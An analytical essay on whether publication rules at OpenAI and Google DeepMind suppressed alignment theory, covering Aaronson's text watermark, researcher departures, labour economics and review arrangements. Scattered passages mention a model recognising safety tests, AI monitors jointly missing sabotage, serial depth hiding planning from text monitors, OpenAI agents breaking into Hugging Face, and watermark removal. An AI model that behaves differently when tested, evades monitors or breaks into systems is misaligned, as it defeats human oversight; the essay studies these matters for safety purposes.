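A language model writes by giving each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) a probability and then choosing one at random. Aaronson replaced the random choice with one that only looks random. His program uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. If the model gives a word probability p, the program calculates r^(1/p) and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and r is 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The scores are 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, and 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the program writes "dog".

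This doesn't distort the model's probabilities. In logarithmic form, the rule is to pick the word with the smallest value of −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, this value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Among several such events, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the words' probabilities, which sum to 1, so the program picks each word with its original probability p. Over many different contexts, it writes "cat" 80% of the time, matching the model's probability. Aaronson said this was the part that most surprised people he explained the scheme to.

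Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the chosen words tend to have high ones. Those numbers average 0.5 in text written by a person. If the model had two equally likely words to choose from each time, the chosen word's number averages 2/3, because it is the higher of two random numbers. Over 100 such choices, the average for human text typically differs from 0.5 by only about 0.03, so a gap of 0.17 stands out. If the model is certain of every word, the scheme leaves no mark because it has no choice to influence.

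Aaronson talked about this work in public almost from the start. He described his projects in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, in November 2022, and again in an interview with AXRP (2023). The abstract of a university lecture in spring 2023 mentions watermarking, hidden "backdoors" in AI models and a theory of the risk from accelerating AI (UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory, *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson*, 2023). That October he lectured on the social as well as technical obstacles to using such methods (Stanford Mathematics Research Center, *Neurocryptography*, 2023).

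OpenAI built a prototype of Aaronson's watermarking scheme, and he was preparing a paper on it. In his 2025 talk he cited watermarking papers by several other people but none of his own, so other theorists seem to have learned of the scheme mainly from lectures and slides. He didn't say that OpenAI had stopped him from publishing, and he may just have been too busy to finish the paper.

OpenAI decided not to use the watermark. In May 2024 Aaronson still hoped to spend his last months there moving it towards deployment. He later said the company had worried, among other things, that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had put what he called an extremely similar method into Gemini, and that Google had published a paper on text watermarking in October 2024. This happened even though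 DeepMind is better known than OpenAI for its embargo. OpenAI had let Aaronson talk about the idea, so its choice not to use the watermark was a product decision rather than a publication rule.

### What outsiders did with the idea

In its simplest form, the scheme makes a model give the same answer whenever someone repeats a prompt, because the numbers depend only on the key and the last few words. If asked for a random fruit a hundred times, an ordinary model will name several, but the watermarked model would name the same one every time. This repetition would reveal the watermark and make the product worse.

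Theorists outside OpenAI worked on watermarking. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, a watermark can be undetectable to anyone without the key, even someone who asks for many answers. Their method has the model choose its opening words truly at random, then uses those words to vary the later choices. The same year, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under their own assumptions, an attacker who can make small random changes to a text and tell whether it is still good can eventually remove any watermark.

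Aaronson said that Christ, Gunn, Zamir and Barak had gone well beyond his own insights. He also credited Christ, Gunn and Neekon Vafa with finding technical problems in an influential 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. In this small area, outsiders extended and corrected the theory quickly, although the original scheme had circulated without a full paper. Talks can sometimes substitute for a paper, but ordinary employees may be less free to give them than Aaronson, who was only on leave and, as far as he knew, had signed no agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

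Since leaving, he has built a group in Austin to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. In the 2025 talk, he said the central difficulty has been finding good problems, because progress in the field has been "almost entirely empirical". He had written earlier on his blog that invitations to define some vague idea are very common, but that well-defined conjectures, ready to be proved or refuted, are much rarer. He doesn't mention permission to publish among the obstacles.

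A paper he wrote with an undergraduate, John Dunbar, shows how much preparation such a problem can need. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, had asked in effect whether a surprising regularity in a neural network always has an explanation short enough to check. For many random networks the question makes no sense, because they give nearly the same output for every input. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when it does make sense, at least for networks vastly wider than they are deep. The function each neuron applies to its input must average zero over a bell curve of inputs. The paper doesn't answer Christiano's question, but it allows other theorists to pose it properly.

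### Posts in place of papers

The number of papers will also fall if researchers publish the same ideas in another form. Suppose a team that publishes ten results a year goes from eight papers and two posts to four papers and six posts. Its paper count halves, but readers still get ten results.

The 80-paper study ran into this problem. It included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", collections of short research notes, because Anthropic called them papers on its website. The commenter in the forum discussion said that Google DeepMind had blog posts of a comparable standard, but the study left those out because the company didn't call them papers. Finke, by contrast, undercounted Anthropic's work. He collected posts from its main research page, but a reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appeared only on a separate alignment blog.

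Theorists were publishing work in forum posts long before the recent complaints about publication rules. The research on debate included important posts in December 2020 and June 2024, which a count of papers alone would miss. So theory appearing in posts today isn't a sign that researchers are avoiding review, and a company's review can cover posts too.

Lists that include posts can also mislead. Shallow Review lists fourteen papers and posts from Google DeepMind's safety teams, including several from 2025. None contains a theorem about debate, although the company's researchers published one in June 2025. Someone who relied on this list alone would wrongly conclude that the company had stopped doing such theory.

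If strict publication rules push researchers towards informal posts, the number of posts should rise just after a rule changes, mostly in subjects where papers have become hard to approve. Nobody has published such figures. Researchers may also prefer posts because they take less time to write.

### An interpretability team changes direction

The best-explained change of research subject at either company was in experimental work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to hope to understand nearly completely how a model works inside. In late 2025 it announced that it would prioritize narrower problems on which it could test its methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained why in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

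One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, the subject of its published negative results. For the first half of 2024 the researchers tried to improve the tool's scores on measures that Nanda called mediocre, and he thought they had learned little because a better score didn't show that the tool was useful. They then tried it on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting explanations when nobody knew what a model was doing, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find or change.

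Nanda's other main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, it found none, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on those that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model seemed to stop recognising the tests, so they could try them again. This was useful and took no deep understanding of the model. Nanda said such a study would have been impossible a year earlier, because older models were much worse at recognising tests.

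The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and looks for a task on current models that can stand in for it. Its members may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they try to find an objective test of whether they have learned anything true and useful.

Nanda didn't mention publication rules, but that proves as little as Rohin Shah's silence about them. The direction of the change is more informative. To get papers past a reviewer worried about Gemini, the team would have done well to stay with abstract questions and avoid the company's newest models. Instead, Nanda said the team had been reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, the sort of material a competitor would like to see, and finding a lot of "weird stuff" in them.

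Delaney and colleagues also thought interpretability was relatively unproblematic to publish. Nanda said he had posted the team's new strategy at four in the morning the day before. The timing suggests that the release was not carefully managed, although it may have been approved earlier.

Publication pressure is therefore a poor explanation for this change, and the scientific reasons are enough to explain it. Another kind of commercial pressure is harder to rule out. A company that cares mainly about its products will usually prefer research on current models to research that may become useful in ten years, and the new approach suits that preference, whatever the team's motives were.

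Alignment theory would struggle to meet the team's new standard. The off-switch theorem has no objective test on today's models, and a theorist can easily spend more than two weeks looking for the right definition. If other teams adopted similar standards, theory could shrink even if reviewers never refused a paper. A similar shift has also happened outside the companies, where company reviewers have no say. Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI, which once led research on agent foundations, moved away from it because its leaders had become "increasingly pessimistic" that it would produce significant results in time.

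## Did publication rules drive theorists out?

Publication rules can reduce the amount of theory a company produces even if reviewers never reject a paper, because the rules can lead theorists to leave or not apply. The best-known theorists to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave other reasons. The people who complained about publishing worked on policy, economics and security. But the rules could have much of their effect earlier and less visibly than through resignations, when people decide where to work and what to work on.

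### How strict rules select researchers

Researchers differ in how much they care about publishing. Suppose a company employs 30 theorists. Ten don't mind secrecy, ten would put up with it for 15% more pay, and ten wouldn't accept it at any price. If the company tightens its rules without raising pay, 20 of them eventually leave. The remaining ten, if asked, will say the rules don't bother them. This is a reason to be cautious about reassurances from current staff, such as Leo Gao's remark that he had never met resistance at OpenAI.

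Those who stay may also change what they work on. Suppose a theorist can choose between a problem worth 10 points to the field, with a 30% chance of approval for publication, and one worth 5 points, with a 90% chance. The first is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average and the second 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she picks the second, less important problem. This change wouldn't show up in a count of refused papers, because no reviewer has refused her anything, or in her publication list, which still looks healthy.

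Both effects are plausible, but their size depends on how much researchers will give up to publish. Economists have measured this for biologists, though not for alignment theorists.

### What biologists gave up

The best-known measurement is *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004). Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc (a temporary research job after the PhD) at leading universities and medical centres. According to MIT's lecture notes for a 2015 labour economics course, he collected 164 job offers from 66 people who each had more than one. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue her own research.

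He needed several offers per person because strong candidates can get both more money and more freedom. For example, a strong biologist might get three offers of $100,000 from open employers and one of $120,000 from a secretive employer, while a weaker biologist might get one open offer of $50,000 and three secretive ones of $60,000. Each would earn a sixth less in an open job. But the open offers average $87,500 and the secretive ones $75,000, so comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that openness raises pay.

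Stern's data showed a similar pattern. Across all offers, science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. But when he compared offers made to the same person, the science-oriented jobs paid about 17% less. The estimate was −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, and e^(−0.19) is about 0.83. (MIT's notes round the difference to 20%.) The results were similar when he left out academic jobs, so they don't just reflect low university salaries.

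The discount may understate how much the biologists valued openness. In Stern's model, an employer also gains from researchers who keep up with their field, and it passes some of that gain on to them. If a biologist values openness at $20,000 a year, and her employer gains $10,000 from it and passes on half, her pay falls by only $15,000.

MIT's notes add that the discount needn't reflect a love of open science. Papers show later employers how good a researcher is, so a young biologist may accept lower pay now to earn more later. The motive matters for theorists too, because one who publishes to build a reputation may tolerate strict rules once she has it, whereas one who wants critics to find her mistakes will still want to publish at the end of her career.

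### Biologists and AI researchers

In both fields, people with doctorates choose between universities and companies with valuable secrets, and outsiders judge them largely by their papers. But the sums of money differ greatly between the two fields. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers through American census and employment records. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

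If theorists were like the average biologist in Stern's study, someone earning $400,000 in an open job would want about $480,000 to accept a closed one. A large AI company could pay that without much trouble, so strict rules would drive out only the people who wouldn't accept them for higher pay.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Students who cared about recognition or contributing to society wanted more pay to give it up, as did those who rated their own ability highly or came from top institutions.

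A company that restricts publishing may therefore fill its posts easily but still miss some of the best candidates. Sauermann and Roach drew that conclusion from an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, described in *The Price of Silence*. They also found that some scientists regard publishing as a burden.

Many AI researchers evidently accept publishing less. After moving permanently from universities to industry, they write 65% fewer papers a year on average and take out 530% more patents, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of findings by Akcigit and colleagues. Publication review can explain only part of the fall in papers, because product work also leaves less time to write them. Patents can give engineers some of the recognition they lose by not publishing, but a theorist is unlikely to get a patent for a proof about off switches.

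None of these studies looked at alignment theorists, who may care more about contributing to society and less about money than most researchers do. Theorists also need a company's computers and unreleased models less than experimenters do. Both differences suggest that strict rules would deter theorists more than most researchers, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Who left, and what they said

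The table lists people who did theoretical or conceptual safety work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and then left. Paul Christiano explained his departure in an interview with TIME. Geoffrey Irving explained his later moves in two essays, *Why I joined AISI* and *Reflections on AISI*. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute. The last column refers only to the reason shown.

| Person | Left | Went to | Reason given | Does it mention publishing? |
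|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, January 2021 | The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded | "definitely the biggest thing was wanting to return to theoretical research" | No |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI, by 2022 | ARC, then METR | Not established | Not established |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | AISI | "Coordination is important and under-resourced" | No |
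| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | No |
| Scott Aaronson | OpenAI, 2024 | University of Texas at Austin | His two-year leave ended | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI, 2026 | Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded | "for family reasons" | No |

Christiano is the clearest case of a theorist leaving a company to do theory. He told TIME that his doctorate was in learning theory and that theoretical research was his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments at OpenAI mainly because experimental alignment research was undeveloped and he thought he could help it get started. He didn't describe reviewers blocking his theoretical work.

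Christiano's silence about publication rules is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign bans on criticism since at least 2019, and if he signed one, he had a reason to be tactful. But he did volunteer other reasons for leaving that don't flatter the company. Several people he worked with were leaving to found Anthropic, so he had less reason to talk to people at OpenAI, and he thought policy debates needed people who "aren't seen as lab partisans".

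The timing of Irving's departure from Google DeepMind is slightly more consistent with a complaint about publishing. He left ten months after Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers to hold off on sharing their work. But the company had published his theorem on doubly-efficient debate just a month before he left, and he kept writing papers with his former colleagues there. If he had left because he couldn't publish, he probably wouldn't have chosen co-authors who still needed the company's approval.

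Barnes's move is weak evidence either way. She went on to test what AI models can do, and METR, which grew out of that work, is independent of the AI companies. She could have moved because she wanted independence, was interested in evaluation or was frustrated with OpenAI. Kokotajlo is a borderline case because he worked on governance and forecasting, though much of his writing was conceptual.

### Better places to do theory

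Of the explanations that don't involve publishing, the best supported is that theorists left for better conditions elsewhere. But Christiano created the place he moved to, ARC, which had no other researchers at first. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher*, he said that his first hires would probably work on his kind of theory, because that was what most excited him.

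Economic theory gives a reason to expect this pattern even without publication rules. In a 2008 model described in MIT's notes, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein treat research as a chain of stages that must all succeed to yield a valuable product. A company can tell its scientists which problem to work on, but it has to pay them extra for giving up the freedom to choose. A university can pay less because it leaves that choice to them, but they may switch to a problem they find more interesting.

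A stage of research is better done in a company when p × Π > z, where p is the chance that the stage succeeds, Π is the value of reaching the next stage, and z is how much a scientist dislikes being told what to do, measured in money. Suppose a product worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages, each with a one-in-three chance. Before wages, an attempt at the last stage is worth about $3.3 billion and an attempt at the first about $170,000. If z is $200,000, it hardly matters at the last stage but exceeds the expected gain at the first, so early work is better done where scientists are free to choose their own work.

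Alignment theory is far from any product, so the model predicts that much of it would happen outside companies. The fit is imperfect, because the main benefit of a good theorem about AI safety might be preventing a disaster, which never appears as revenue. The model also defines freedom as the freedom to choose a problem, and a company could grant a theorist that freedom but still refuse to let her publish her paper.

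By 2026 theorists had more places to go. Resolution combined researchers from AISI's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured university job for this kind of research. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It had raised $160 million and had nearly 30 staff within its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

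Resolution wants that much money partly because it plans to automate much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power. Its founders argue that theory makes automation easier, because a proof is a better guide to promising directions than a large number of experiments. If they are right, theorists may come to need the resources that used to be a reason to work at a large company, and Resolution will be competing with the companies on those resources.

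Another nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), wants to develop exact definitions of safety and proofs of what is achievable. It draws on cryptography, where researchers have often turned vague ideas into precise ones. These organisations may attract theorists from companies in future, but they can't be why Christiano left in 2021 or Irving in 2023.

### Priorities, trust and independence

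A company's shift towards products can drive researchers away whatever its publication rules are. One researcher interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) had worked in industry since finishing a PhD but was returning to a university, unhappy that the company had shifted its focus to external clients. Others had moved to industry for its resources or to escape the search for funding. Researchers in both places said freedom was a main reason for their choice, so researchers don't always see industry as less free.

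Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 supports the same explanation, though he led mostly experimental work. A case closer to theory is that of a Google DeepMind safety researcher who had written his doctoral thesis on power-seeking AI and resigned in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon. He objected to its lack of binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. His dispute was about how Google's customers would use AI, so a looser publication policy would not have resolved it.

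Product priorities and publication rules are hard to separate completely. A company under pressure from competitors is likely to tighten its rules and move people to product work at about the same time, so someone who says she left over "priorities" may mean both. No theorist in the table drew that connection, though.

Lost trust best explains Kokotajlo's departure and probably contributed to Rosie Campbell's in late 2024. Campbell worked on policy at OpenAI, not on alignment theory, and had been close to Miles Brundage, who had just resigned partly over publishing constraints. OpenAI had also broken up their team. She told colleagues that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and by the departure of people who had shaped the company's culture. She no longer saw a place there for her kind of work.

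Campbell urged those who stayed to say true things even when inconvenient, which suggests some concern about candour. But she didn't say anyone had stopped her from publishing, and she thanked OpenAI for having supported "slightly weird" policy research. Her message is better evidence that a team can break up after its leader leaves than that reviewers drove her out. If Brundage left partly because of the rules, they may have contributed indirectly to her departure.

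Independence mattered to Christiano and Brundage, but it is probably a weaker reason to leave for theorists than for people who write about regulation. Readers may reasonably doubt a company employee who argues that her employer needs less regulation, but they have less reason to doubt her proof, since they can check it. A theorist who also wants to influence policy, as Christiano did, has more to gain from leaving.

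Some researchers have left because they no longer thought the work was needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He expected current methods to be enough. He had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, which are nonprofits, so corporate publication rules can't have been the cause. The same change of mind could reduce the number of theorists inside companies, and outsiders might easily mistake that for an effect of secrecy.

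### Theorists who stayed, joined or returned

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind when they published the prover-estimator protocol, two months after news of the embargo. This is weak evidence that publication rules had not made the companies unbearable for theorists, because they are only two people and theorists who manage to publish their work are the ones most likely to stay.

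Aaronson had a university job to return to, so his decision to join OpenAI is weak evidence of how a young theorist would see a permanent post.

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and as a non-voting observer on the company's board. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he said that the appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

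Christiano's return as a board member shows that he was willing to work with OpenAI again, but not that he would accept its publication rules as a researcher. Board members oversee the company and don't normally submit theoretical work to its reviewers.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Exit interviews would help if someone other than the employer conducted them and kept the answers anonymous. People often leave for several reasons, so a general question about why they left isn't enough. It would be more useful to ask whether a theorist would have stayed if approval had taken a week, or if the company had guaranteed her the right to publish anything without product details. If she would have left anyway to run her own group, publication review didn't drive her out.

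One theorist's destination is weak evidence of why they left. Nonprofits and universities usually offer freer publishing, more independence and more time for theory, so a move to one fits several explanations. Suppose that 80% of theorists who leave because of publication rules go somewhere with looser rules, and that 50% of other leavers do too, because many of the available jobs are there. One such move then multiplies the odds of the publication explanation by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Five independent moves would multiply them by about ten.

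A move between AI companies is better evidence about the effect of publication rules, because both companies have products to sell and neither offers independence. Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic is the best example, but he works on security rather than theory. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind some years before DeepMind tightened its rules, so his move isn't evidence that he was escaping those rules or that he accepted them.

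Refused job offers would reveal the people who never joined. A researcher could repeat Stern's study by asking alignment theorists for all their recent offers, including the pay and publishing conditions, and comparing the offers each person received. There may be too few theorists with several offers to give a precise answer. Sauermann and Roach instead asked people what salary they would want at companies that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. This method works even for people with one offer or none, though people can turn down a hypothetical salary more easily than a real one.

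The companies already have some of the evidence. Their recruiters know which theorists declined an offer, and sometimes why, and their managers know who asked for a guarantee about publishing before accepting. If theorists often ask for assurances like those Anthropic gave Carlini, and companies often refuse, publication rules could be keeping theorists out even though none has resigned over the rules.

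## Which rules would protect secrets and still let theory be discussed?

Anthropic gave Nicholas Carlini private assurances about publishing, but most theorists have less bargaining power and depend on general rules. At least five arrangements might let them discuss their work without revealing a company's secrets, though none suits every theory paper. A theorist inside a company benefits most from a review deadline if her paper contains no secrets, and from approved outside readers if it does.

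Three imaginary papers by the same theorist show why. Her off-switch proof, which shows how that scheme's guarantee can fail, contains no company data.

The monitoring paper finds a flaw in her employer's safety plan. Two AI monitors watch the company's best model, and each misses 1% of sabotage attempts. The plan uses the product of these figures, 0.01%, or one in 10,000, as the share of attempts that get past both. That is right only if the monitors fail independently. If the company trained them on the same examples, they may miss the same attempts, in which case one in 100 would get past both. The mathematics is in standard textbooks, but the company's reliance on the calculation is confidential.

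The architecture paper depends on the unreleased design of a model that can run through its 100 layers 30 times before it writes the next word. That raises its opaque serial depth from 100 layers to 3,000, and the theorist argues that a monitor reading the text would miss most of the model's planning. Readers can't judge this argument without knowing the design.

| Arrangement | Who decides what appears | What stays secret |
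|---|---|---|
| Safety work published by default | The company, when it classes a paper as safety or capability work | Capability research |
| Deadline and written reasons | The company, until the deadline passes | Whatever reviewers can justify cutting |
| Approved outside readers | The company, which also picks the readers | The draft, except from those readers |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Subjects excluded by the access agreement |
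| Theorists employed elsewhere | The author and her institution | Everything the company hasn't told her |

### Publishing safety work by default

Among the large companies, Anthropic has come closest to putting this rule in writing. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three types. Capability research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic usually doesn't publish it, to avoid speeding up such progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether models are really aligned and how well those training methods work. Anthropic doesn't explicitly promise to publish the last two types, though a reader could infer that it will, since capability research is the only type it says it withholds.

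Anthropic may not have a firm default for publication. Two of its senior researchers have described weighing each paper's benefits against its drawbacks. This approach differs from a default mainly for papers that nobody feels strongly about. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts have neither a champion nor an opponent. All 60 would be published under a publish-by-default rule, and none under the nondisclosure-by-default rule that MIRI adopted in 2018. The researchers' remarks don't show what Anthropic does with such drafts.

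Carlini understood the policy much as the 2023 document suggests. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products, which it doesn't treat as research, but does publish safety research because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He based this on more than twenty hours of conversations with staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. But he was writing as he joined, before he had tried to publish anything there, and he works on security. He also had those private assurances, which others might not get and which he would have needed less if the default were completely reliable.

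There is even less evidence about theory. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that theoretical and conceptual research has a place in AI safety, but that it expected work grounded in experiments to matter most. The company has probably applied its policy to few proofs.

The off-switch proof should pass easily under this rule. The monitoring paper is also safety research, but a default based on subject doesn't settle whether the paper may reveal confidential facts about the company's systems. The rule gives conflicting answers for the architecture paper, because its conclusion is about safety but its main premise comes from unpublished capability research.

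A company's best objection is that nobody can reliably separate the two kinds of research. Anthropic acknowledges a long argument over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also makes money, "really" was safety research, though Anthropic thinks it was. A company that published such methods by default would help its rivals build better products, and it couldn't take the papers back. This is a strong objection to publishing every training method, but it gives little reason to withhold the off-switch proof.

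### A deadline and written reasons

A company could give its reviewers 30 days to object in writing to an employee's paper and treat silence as approval. No large AI company has publicly announced such a rule. The closest proposal is for outside evaluators. On 14 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit, asked developers to allow timely publication of assessments and to be open about redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

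A deadline after which silence counts as approval helps most when reviewers are busy. Suppose a paper needs five approvals, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of never responding. Without the deadline, a paper that nobody objects to gets all five approvals only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time. With the deadline, it always gets through.

Requiring reviewers to give written reasons would also help. A reviewer of the off-switch proof would have to name a harm and would probably struggle to find one. A reviewer of the monitoring paper could reasonably write that the flaw still exists and ask for time to fix it. The company should then have to set a date, because otherwise it could delay the paper indefinitely by never fixing the monitors. The architecture paper would probably still fail review, but if the reviewer wrote that only the number of passes was secret, the theorist could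 replace 30 with a variable and resubmit.

Lawyers would have good reason to resist, because a memo saying "we can't publish this because our monitors have the flaw it describes" would be valuable evidence for anyone suing the company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reviewers who fear a lawsuit may write something vague or discourage the topic before anyone drafts a paper. A deadline can also backfire, because a reviewer who hasn't had time to read a paper may refuse it to be safe.

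A company could reduce these problems by having reviewers choose from a short list of reasons, such as "describes an unreleased design", and mark the relevant passages. It could also make a refusal expire after another 30 days if the reviewer hadn't read the paper. Neither change would stop a manager from discouraging a topic in conversation.

### Approved outside readers

A company can also let selected outsiders read a draft in confidence. Anthropic has done this with its risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its own models is low. It shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare the public argument with the full one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

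A reviewer may need more than the draft. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for a later report. METR tried to mark everywhere its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so the arrangement has lasted beyond a single trial.

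Risk reports aren't alignment theory, because they rely heavily on tests of particular models. But a risk report and the monitoring paper both deal with an argument that a system is safe, and the reader has to find the weak step in it. An approved reader could confirm that the company's plan assumes independent failures, then say publicly that the problem exists or that the company has fixed it. The same reader could check the architecture paper using the real number of passes and, without revealing the number, announce whether the paper's conclusion holds.

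A list of approved readers is useful for the off-switch proof before submission but, judging by the history of debate, is a poor substitute for publishing it.

OpenAI has publicly supported outside scrutiny in general, saying in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". But one of the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 said the company had authorised his exchange with an outside reader. A written record of who may read which draft, and through which channel, would make disputes over authorisation less likely.

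The company's best objection is that every additional reader could leak secrets. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two readers and 18% with twenty. Honest readers can also have secrets stolen from them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to show the architecture paper to two people instead of twenty, but they don't justify restricting the monitoring paper's mathematics, which is already in textbooks.

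### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can find problems that its staff never wrote up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October.

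The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

Both companies said they were asking for less than this suggested. Anthropic said it wanted to approve reports only from new firms, and OpenAI said it wanted only to make redactions. OpenAI added that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person familiar with them.

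A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

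A company can influence a report without having a veto over it. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two nonprofits also adjusted the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions, but told readers that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

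In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

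Redaction does more damage to a proof than to an evaluation. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Sato listed the redactions, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions hadn't affected the conclusions. Readers who trust METR can still use the report. But if a company cuts one lemma from a proof, readers can't check anything that depends on it.

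### Why a right to publish findings doesn't cover theory

These agreements give publication rights to the evaluators but not to the employees they talk to. METR's right to publish at Anthropic covers assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. That doesn't include a theorem about an idealised machine.

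Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A proof is unusually easy to establish independently, since a competent reader only has to check it, so this condition wouldn't stop Apollo from publishing the off-switch proof if the theorist explained it to them. But the proof has no obvious place in either of the two reports Apollo plans, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

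Even if an evaluator published the theorist's idea, it would appear as the evaluator's finding. The theorist would still need her employer's permission to post her own paper, claim credit for the result or discuss the next step with someone at a university.

The monitoring paper fits this arrangement much better. METR could examine Anthropic's monitors, find the shared failures and publish the result as an assessment of a safety practice. The architecture paper fits poorly, because Anthropic doesn't share any model architectures with METR. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company saw a high risk that such information would leak. METR could still tell readers that it hadn't seen the design.

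A theorist might also find it useful to discuss an unfinished idea with embedded evaluators. Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, so a theorist there has six outsiders she can talk to fairly safely. But their job is to assess risk, so they may not be the right people to check a lemma.

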